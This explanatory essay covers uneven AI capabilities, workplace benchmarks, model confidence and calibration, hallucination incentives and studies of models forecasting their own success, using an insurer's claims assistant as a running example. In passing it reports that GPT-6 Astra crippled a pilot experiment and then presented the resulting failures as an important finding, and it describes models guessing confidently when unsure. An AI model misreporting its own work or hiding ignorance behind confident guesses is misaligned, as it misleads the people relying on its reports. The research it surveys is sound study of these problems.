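Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave the unevenness of AI skills its usual name in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4, then the leading language model. One set of 18 tasks involved a new shoe, from brainstorming ideas to writing a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks than those without it and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their results more than 40% better.

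The researchers had designed another task to be just beyond GPT-4's skills. Consultants had to advise a clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. Details in the interview notes changed the answer, though the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. Consultants without AI got it right about 84% of the time, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right.

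To a manager, both assignments are ordinary consulting work, but a language model's skills depend on what its training happened to cover. Public text contains many finished press releases but far fewer records of a consultant noticing that an interview contradicted a spreadsheet. Post-training makes these skills more uneven, because developers can reward a model easily and often when a program can check the answer, as with code and mathematics, while good advice is much harder to reward.

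The 2023 results are a poor guide to which tasks are difficult today, but AI performance is still uneven. OpenAI has published success rates for the coding agents its own researchers use, which the Russian technology site iXBT summarises in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training and 72% of technical questions. Within the same small profession, they succeeded on only 29% of tasks that involved building environments to train and test models, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Leading models also differ in what they do best. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1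 in software engineering.

Ethan Mollick, who took part in the consultant study, still finds the frontier jagged. His One Useful Thing essay *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes the model Anthropic released in November 2026 as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. The remaining gaps are harder to describe because they no longer involve simple errors or invented facts. They are also harder for an employer to spot, since a wrong total is easier to notice than a poor choice of what to work on.

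### Two measures of real work in late 2026

Most benchmarks need answers that a program can mark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this requirement favors clear-cut tasks, so the benchmarks overstate what AI can do in messier real work. Two projects avoid this problem by having people judge the results.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* says it has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. One that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 464* is to re-create a client's engagement ring as a design. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with the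 one the paid professional delivered. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Clark gives the scores from a July 2026 update, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives those of later models.

| Published | System | Automation rate |
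|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Epoch AI has instead tested models on its own staff's work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first full round, held in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. Graders checked the work by hand against the requirements Epoch AI sets for its employees.

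In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the task requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

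In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

Claude Fable 5.2 matched a professional on 41.3% of the freelance projects but fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees. These results are compatible because a project that falls short of the professional's work earns no credit on the Remote Labor Index, whereas Epoch AI's average counts every requirement the model meets. A model that does four projects out of ten perfectly and fails completely at the other six would score 40% on either scale. A model that meets 80% of the requirements on every project would average 80% by Epoch AI's method, but its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index could be zero if the unmet requirements always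 left its work worse than the professional's.

The work is different too. A freelance project usually comes with a brief and the necessary files, since the freelancer is an outsider. Epoch AI's tasks depend more on how one organisation likes things done and on deciding what is worth reporting. The standard for the freelance projects is to match what one freelancer delivered, whereas Epoch AI's is to meet a demanding employer's full list of requirements. Epoch AI also used only 11 tasks, so its averages could shift noticeably if it had picked a few different ones.

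Even the ranking of models depends on the test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional assignments that gives partial credit. TheZvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that the two are level on Epoch AI's index and that Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, leads the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. From users' reactions, TheZvi concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. An insurer that chose a model by its test ranking could easily pick the wrong one for handling claims.

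### Is workplace knowledge missing from the training data?

One explanation for these failures is that much of what people know about their work never gets into training data. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) distinguishes implicit knowledge, which someone could in principle infer from other records, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and people often cannot put into words. Digital records contain only faint traces of tacit knowledge, so models trained on them learn little of it.

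Shaw once visited a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room. The room collected data from the whole plant, but the company had less control than it expected. Experienced operators had been anticipating trouble by noticing an unfamiliar smell or a change in the sound of a machine as they walked around, and they could do neither from the control room. Shaw finds something similar in software. Several papers at a 2026 conference used AI to recover a program's design from its code. They largely recovered how the parts fitted together, but not the designers' reasons for arranging them that way.

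An older example from insurance needs a different explanation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Machines Can't Do (Yet) in Real Work Settings* describes a system that assessed life insurance applicants from their medical records. Doctors prescribe a common anti-nausea drug both to cancer patients in chemotherapy and to pregnant women, and the system could not distinguish the two uses. Plenty of medical text explains the distinction, and a current language model with access to the rest of the record would probably get it right. The article itself notes that the limits of AI keep changing.

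Recent progress also suggests that tacit knowledge may not be a permanent barrier. Physical skill is the classic example of tacit knowledge, since most people who can ride a bicycle cannot explain how they keep their balance. Yet Anthropic's models have improved quickly at controlling robots. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in TheZvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the improvement extends to robot tasks on which the model was never explicitly trained.

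In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher tried to hand three typical office tasks to the best agents of the time. Hong and colleagues recall that the agents failed at all three, though the researcher expected this to change by the end of the decade. By October 2026, Epoch AI had dropped basic chart-making from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI had also partly automated that step in its daily work. OpenAI's researchers still believe they are better than their agents at judging which ideas are worth testing, though one of them was not at all sure this would last.

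But supplying the missing knowledge is not always enough. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style for graphics, and the model still produced a cluttered chart where a human designer drew a simple one. Robots may also be an easier case, because the camera shows the model whether a movement worked, whereas a claims assistant that is never told the outcomes of its decisions has no such feedback to correct its mistakes.

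Suppose an experienced claims handler knows that a certain plumber writes vague invoices but always does the work. The insurer could give the assistant this information by adding a note to the plumber's file or by providing the outcomes of earlier disputes. If only the handler has the information, a more capable model will lack it too.

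## Why a model's confidence does not measure its competence

A missing skill does less harm if the claims assistant hands over the claims it cannot judge. The model's confidence is an unreliable trigger for this handover because it comes from the same training as the answers, and training adjusts it only on the cases in the training data. On other claims, confidence can be high for reasons unrelated to skill.

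### Confidence far from the training data

The problem is easiest to see in a classifier, a learning system that sorts inputs into categories. Its last layer gives each category a score, which can be any number, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + … + e^(f_K))

Here f_k is the score for category k and K is the number of categories. The probabilities add up to 1, and people usually read the largest one as the classifier's confidence. This confidence depends only on the differences between the scores.

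Suppose the insurer trains a small network to sort invoices into "genuine" and "forged", and every training invoice is for less than €1,000. Let d be the invoice total in thousands of euros, and suppose the network ends up with a score of 2d for "genuine" and d for "forged". Its confidence in "genuine" is then

e^(2d) / (e^(2d) + e^d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The network's confidence is 73% for an invoice of €1,000, which is at the edge of the training data, and 99.3% for an invoice of €5,000. The network has learned nothing about invoices as large as the second one. Its confidence is higher there only because the two scores lie on straight lines that move apart as the amount grows.

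Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks becomes highly confident on inputs far from the training data. A ReLU is an operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a straight-line function of the input. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing, so the confidence approaches 100%. The proof covers almost every direction, under a condition that ordinary trained networks are very likely to meet.

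A common correction for overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant before applying softmax. In the invoice example, dividing by 2 lowers the confidence at €5,000 from 99.3% to 92.4%, but the confidence reaches 99.3% again at €10,000.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly cover photographs, where brightness has a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and cats, and then showed it photographs of house numbers. Its average confidence was 95% on new pictures of the familiar objects and 80% on the house numbers, for which every possible answer was wrong. Confidence still helped to distinguish the two sets of pictures, with an AUROC of 0.85, but a cut-off that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures would also have accepted 78% of the house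 numbers.

Hein and colleagues then trained a network to give low confidence on images of artificial noise. Its average confidence on the house numbers fell to 26%, and it recognised the familiar objects as well as before. On photographs of classrooms, however, average confidence stayed at about 74%. The researchers found confidence harder to reduce when the unfamiliar pictures were structured like the training pictures. This is a problem for the insurer, because a claim that its assistant cannot judge will usually look much like an ordinary claim.

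Language models also use softmax, to turn scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. The theorem does not carry over directly, since their inputs come from a fixed list of tokens and most models contain components that keep the internal numbers within a range. But their probabilities are a flawed measure of competence for another reason. They describe how likely a piece of text is, so a true statement can have a low probability simply because there are many other ways to phrase it.

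### Noise and ignorance

A confidence of 60% can mean two different things. Suppose the insurer's records contain many photographs of a certain kind of scratch on a car door. Other vehicles caused 60% of these scratches and shopping trolleys caused the rest, but the photographs don't show which. An assistant that gives "another vehicle" a 60% chance is doing as well as it can from a photograph alone. Statisticians call the remaining uncertainty aleatoric uncertainty, or noise.

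Suppose a claim concerns a damaged heat pump, and the training data contained no heat pumps. If the assistant gives some cause of the damage a 60% chance, no past heat pump cases support that number. This is epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance. Training on heat pump cases would reduce it, but a thousand more photographs of scratches would leave the scratch estimate at 60%.

The difference matters because the remedies differ. For the scratch, the assistant could ask the customer for a witness statement, since the uncertainty is noise only while the photograph is the only evidence. For the heat pump, more documents may not help an assistant that cannot interpret them, so it should hand the claim over.

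Training teaches a network about noise quite well. The usual penalty for each training case is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right answer. If q is the probability it gives to "another vehicle", its average penalty on the scratches is

−(0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q))

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.67, when q is 0.6. At q = 0.9 it is about 0.98, so training pushes an overconfident network back towards 60%. The heat pump contributes no term to the training penalty. Two networks that differ only in their confidence about it, 51% in one and 99% in the other, therefore have the same penalty, and training does not favor either.

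More training examples of the same kind do not fix this, because each is labelled with its correct category and none is marked as unlike anything the network has seen. One partial remedy is to train several copies from different random starting points and see where they disagree. The 100 copies of BERT described above agreed on ordinary test sentences but differed widely on unusual ones. But copies that have all learned the same shortcut will give the same wrong answer. Hein and colleagues also cite evidence that methods of this kind help correct confidence on familiar inputs but fail to identify unfamiliar ones.

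### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

The insurer could instead add a separate detector that flags any claim unlike the training data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) studied when such a detector can be learned. They used "probably approximately correct" learning, in which a task is learnable if some training method, given enough examples, will very probably come close to the best achievable result in every situation under consideration. They found a condition that any learnable detection task must meet, and used it to prove that in several settings no training method can meet this standard.

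A guarantee is hard to get because the training data contain only familiar claims. Two insurers could have identical past claims, but one will next receive claims for heat pumps, and the other will receive forged invoices that closely resemble genuine ones. A training method would build the same detector for both because it has the same data, and a detector that suits the first insurer may be useless to the second.

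Fang and colleagues call their impossibility results frustrating, but add that some of the conditions behind them may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note that detection works reasonably well in practice and argue that the theory's definition of learnability is too strict, because it requires a single amount of training data to be enough for every situation. If harder situations are allowed to require more data, several of the negative results become positive, and the paper provides training methods that work in those cases.

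The theorems rule out a detector that works on every kind of surprise, but the insurer can still have a useful one. The insurer should test it on surprises that can be foreseen, such as a new product or claims from another country, and expect it to miss some that can't.

### Why a language model guesses

When a language model lacks an answer, it often gives a plausible but false one, which researchers call a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

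The paper traces such errors first to pre-training. Facts like birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn each one only if it appears in the training text. If many birthdays appear there exactly once, many others probably do not appear at all. The paper's theorem implies that if 20% of the birthday facts appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. This applies to models that closely imitate the training text, as pre-training encourages. A program that did not imitate the text this way could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering from a stored list and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

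*Innovation* (2026) notes that the earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala, on which this part builds, defines truth only by the training documents. Under that theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is missing from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper avoids this by counting only falsehoods as errors.

The better-known argument in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is about what happens after pre-training. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess scores p points on average, so guessing scores better than declining whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

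They propose a penalty for wrong answers, which the instructions to the model should state. If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

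Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One declines to answer when it is unsure, and the other always guesses.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |

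The guesser would score ten points higher on an ordinary leaderboard, but a business that had to correct 30 wrong answers would probably prefer the other model.

### How far the incentive argument goes

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it applies to a system whose only goal is the test score. A benchmark measures a finished model, and its developer can choose different rewards for training. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which could penalise wrong answers in its own training however public leaderboards score them. On the paper's argument, a model that declines to answer more often would still look worse on most leaderboards, which discourages developers from building one. This is plausible, but the paper supports it with a proof and a survey of benchmarks, and reports no experiment in which changing the scoring made a model guess less.

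The argument also assumes that the model tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Otherwise, no penalty can make it decline mainly the questions it would get wrong. Better scoring removes a reason for the model to ignore its self-knowledge, but does not provide that self-knowledge.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three outcomes are crude. A slightly wrong date counts the same as dangerous medical advice, and the outcomes don't cover a model that signals doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. The researchers consider it impractical to match a benchmark's penalty to the harm a mistake would do in real use, because that harm varies by application. The insurer has only one application, so it can calculate its own penalty. If each correct decision saves it €5 of staff time and each wrong one costs €15 to put right, the penalty is three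 times the reward, and the assistant should hand over any claim it has less than a 75% chance of getting right.

Giving the assistant access to documents does not remove the incentive to guess, because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful. An assistant that reads a policy correctly may therefore invent a clause when the relevant page is missing from the file.

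### Evidence of usable self-assessment

There is good evidence that language models have some information about their own competence, without which a better scoring rule would achieve little. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format.

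Open questions have no list of options, so the researchers had the model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. The estimates were encouraging on varied tasks and improved with the size of the model. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question correctly before proposing an answer. The predicted probability rose, as it should, when the input included a relevant source or a hint for solving a mathematical problem. A claims assistant with the same ability would be more confident about a policy question when its input included the policy.

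However, the predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where they were less well calibrated. An insurer would want them most for unfamiliar claims. The paper also dates from 2022 and deals with question answering. Forecasting whether a long piece of work with tools will succeed is a different and probably harder test.

Pre-training encourages calibration because the penalty that taught the classifier to give the scratch a 60% chance also applies to every token a language model predicts. Further training can undo some of this benefit. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration before reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and worse calibration after it.

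Researchers have also looked for self-knowledge inside the models. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied Google's small Gemma 2 models and found features that respond to whether a model recognises the name of a film, city, song or sports player. When they strengthened the feature for unfamiliar names, the chat version of the model declined to answer questions about well-known names. Strengthening the feature for familiar names made it invent facts about names it did not recognise. The researchers had found these features in the version without post-training, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing signal.

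Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model declines to answer by default, but features for familiar names suppress that default. It answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about "Michael Batkin", a name it did not recognise. When the researchers interfered with the features involved, it replied that Batkin plays chess.

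These experiments show that a model can contain a signal of ignorance and still give a confident answer. One reason is that the signal depends on whether the model recognises a name, even when the question is about a fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. They attribute this to the familiar name switching off the model's default refusal, even though the model did not have the answer. A claims assistant could make the same mistake with a national chain of garages, recognising the chain's name and then inventing the hourly rate of a branch in Lyon.

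Another reason is that a model's familiarity signal affects its answers only as strongly as training has connected the two. The signal develops in pre-training because it helps the model predict text, as an article about a celebrity reads differently from one about a stranger. Whether an unfamiliar name then leads to "I don't know" depends mostly on post-training. Post-training that rewards lucky guesses and gives nothing for declining to answer tends to weaken the connection but leave the signal in place. Training that rewards calibration can strengthen the connection.

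A researcher with access to the model's internal values could read the signal directly. An insurer that rents its model from a provider usually has no such access, but it can ask the same question several times. Three different birthdays in three attempts would be a clear warning. Three identical answers are weaker evidence, since a model can repeat a mistake.

### How often current models guess

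Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how models handle questions they cannot answer. Its questions cover facts in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and models may decline to answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining does not lower the score.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", a name that is easy to misread. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 50%, although only a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

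In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. That month, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. In November, it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

A low hallucination rate alone does not make a model competent, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, while much larger models led on accuracy. High accuracy does not guarantee a low hallucination rate either. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* covers the first results, from November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the 40 models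 tested, at 53%, but its hallucination rate was 88%. Only four of the 40 gave more right answers than wrong ones.

The October 2026 figures also show how much the choice of model depends on the harm a mistake would do. Readers can use the published scores to estimate how many questions each model got right and wrong, and from that its score under a heavier penalty for wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score (a wrong answer costs 1) | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
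|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 | 44 |

Claude Fable 5.1 scores highest of the three when mistakes carry no penalty, but Gemini 4 Carbon is far ahead when each mistake loses 3 points. The last column only rescores answers the models had already given. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the instructions, and the models might decline more often if told about the heavier one.

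These differences count against a strong version of the incentive argument. All the leading developers face much the same public benchmarks, yet their models range from 4% to 59%. The rate can also fall quickly. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6 Astra must have had some ability to distinguish the questions it could answer from those it could not. GPT-5.6 Sol may have had a similar ability and made little use of it, or the newer model may be better at judging itself. The results fit either explanation. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so it is not comparable with the older results and does not show a relapse.

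A claims assistant mostly reads documents rather than recalling facts, so none of these percentages predicts how it will treat a doubtful claim. The insurer can calculate its own percentage from a sample of claims that experienced handlers have reviewed. Among the claims the assistant did not decide correctly, the insurer would count how many it decided wrongly and how many it handed over.

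## Can models predict their own success and behaviour?

The evidence of self-knowledge so far comes mostly from questions with short answers, but a claims assistant has to work through a whole file. The insurer would like to know at the outset whether the assistant will get a claim right, and also how it tends to behave, such as how often it gives in when a customer insists. Testing can answer both questions, but asking the assistant would be much less work if its answers were accurate.

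### Forecasts for 1,140 coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models could predict their own success, using models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, up to GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their first experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks that a program could mark. They asked each model for the percentage chance that it would solve a task in a single attempt, and warned it that a later failure would be a very serious mistake. They had the model do the task separately.

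All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would succeed at from those they would fail. Overconfidence decreased with general capability among the Claude models, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Only the Claude family appeared to get better at distinguishing successes from failures as capability rose, and most Claude models still scored below several Llama and GPT models on this measure.

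Many current models reason privately before they reply, so they could solve a short task first and then "forecast" the result. The researchers prevented this by switching reasoning off. This makes the experiment artificial in one respect, because a business would often leave reasoning on.

### Nine contracts in a row

An inflated forecast does harm when the model acts on it. In the second experiment, each model played a software contractor and received nine contract offers. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code passed its tests and cost $1 if it failed. The model saw the result of each accepted contract before the next offer, and it was told to take particular note of past failures.

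Barkan and colleagues built the offers from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Nine contracts, each either solvable or unsolvable, can come in 2⁹ = 512 different orders, and the researchers ran one trial for each order. (They adjusted the tasks slightly for GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.) Half of all the contracts were therefore solvable, and the average profit per contract was

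½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, while one that accepts only the solvable contracts earns 50 cents per contract offered. A model that accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the unsolvable ones earns 15 cents.

GPT 4.1's forecasts and acceptance rate barely changed over the nine contracts despite its failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more at the end of the sequence than at the start. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, although it was more capable than Sonnet 4 when Anthropic released the two together.

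The models that learned did so mainly by declining more often. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became no better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones (its AUROC did not improve), but greater caution allowed it to use what ability it had. A model that accepts nearly every contract makes no use of that ability. After nine contracts, every model's average forecast was still above 50%.

The models' decisions were consistent with their forecasts. With equal reward and penalty, the break-even point is a 50% chance of success. Each model kept fairly closely to its own cut-off, which was somewhat risk-averse. The losses came from overconfident forecasts. For example, if a contract has a $1 reward and a $1 penalty, a forecast of an 80% chance of success implies an average gain of 60 cents, but if the real chance is 40%, the model will lose 20 cents on average.

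This is useful for an insurer because it suggests that an assistant's stated confidence influences what it does. It also shows that a written warning isn't always enough, since all the models were given the same instruction to learn from their failures and only some did.

Every model had solved the first group of tasks and failed the second, so a model could do well by recognising which tasks are hard for AI in general, without knowing anything about itself.

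### Forecasts during and after longer work

For the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks in which an agent repairs a reported fault in a real software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command, and after each call the researchers asked it to estimate its chance of success. They expected the estimates to improve as the agent became familiar with the task.

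Most of the ten models did not get better at predicting their own success as they worked. Only four, all from OpenAI, were clearly better at separating success from failure after finishing than at the first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less so. The Sonnet models' ability to separate success from failure improved at first, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence gradually rose on the tasks they would fail. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others, so the lack of reasoning in the earlier experiments probably does not explain the overconfidence.

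In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model do a task and another copy, the forecaster, estimate whether the first would succeed. The 100 software tasks required changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. Before the work began, the forecaster could read the project's code but could not run or change it. Afterwards, it could also inspect the finished patch (the proposed code change). In a further version, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

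| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | about 70% | 73% | about 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | about 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | about 64% | 61% | about 47% |

All three models were slightly worse at telling good work from bad after seeing the finished patch than before the work began. AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5.

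Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a patch shifts attention from how hard the task is to how plausible the patch looks. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the agent started, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was that the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting. After reading a tidy patch, the forecaster gave an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

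Favouritism towards their own work does not explain the models' overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

Telling reviewers to look for bugs lowered their forecasts of success and sometimes uncovered the real problem. In one task, an agent had to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. An ordinary reviewer thought the one-line change was sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later step would drop the identifier again and gave the patch a 25% chance, and it did fail.

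The bug hunt's average effect depended on the model. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it reduced confidence almost equally on failed patches (about 12 points) and successful ones (about 11). A simple statistical correction makes this kind of uniform reduction better. It cut the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and success rate across bands of confidence, to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failed patches than on successful ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, 16 against 8 for Claude), which suggests that the search found real faults. The bug hunt also cost more than twice as much per task.

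A forecaster that read the unfinished work at intervals became less confident of success over time. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. But confidence fell almost as much in failed runs as in successful ones, so a business could not have used the decline to stop failing work early. Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in the Sonnet models. This may be because their agents judged their own progress, whereas here another copy of the model read the record, but the models and tasks also differed.

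The overconfidence is too large to be due to chance. When a model solves 22 tasks out of 100, chance could move that rate by about 8 points either way, but Gemini's forecast after the work was 55 points too high. The AUROC figures are much less certain because they depend on so few successes. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. All four include the 0.5 expected from guessing. The earlier forecasts did better than the later ones for three models, but each difference could be due to chance. The better discrimination of Claude and Gemini after the bug hunt could be due to chance too.

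Agreement between models from different companies was poor evidence that the work was good. Before the work began, the three models agreed in 87% of the tasks on whether a patch would succeed, but their shared prediction was correct in only 13% of those cases. When they looked for bugs in the finished patches, they agreed in 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those.

### Results for newer models

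Overconfidence has persisted in several later models, including very capable ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers removed 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model's forecasts for the other 87 averaged 61.7%, but it settled only nine of them, or 10.3%.

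The model was badly overconfident but still very good at its work, since it settled nine open conjectures. Its forecasts were also useful for choosing which conjectures to attempt, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least a 75% chance of success, compared with five of the other 70. When it failed, it had often found a plausible way to simplify the problem and treated this as nearly a full proof, an error similar to the plausible patches in the software study.

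The 51-point gap probably overstates the model's general overconfidence, because the model chose the problems itself and kept only those with high forecasts. Such a list will contain many of its overestimates. The study also covers only one model in one field, and its AUROC depends on nine successes.

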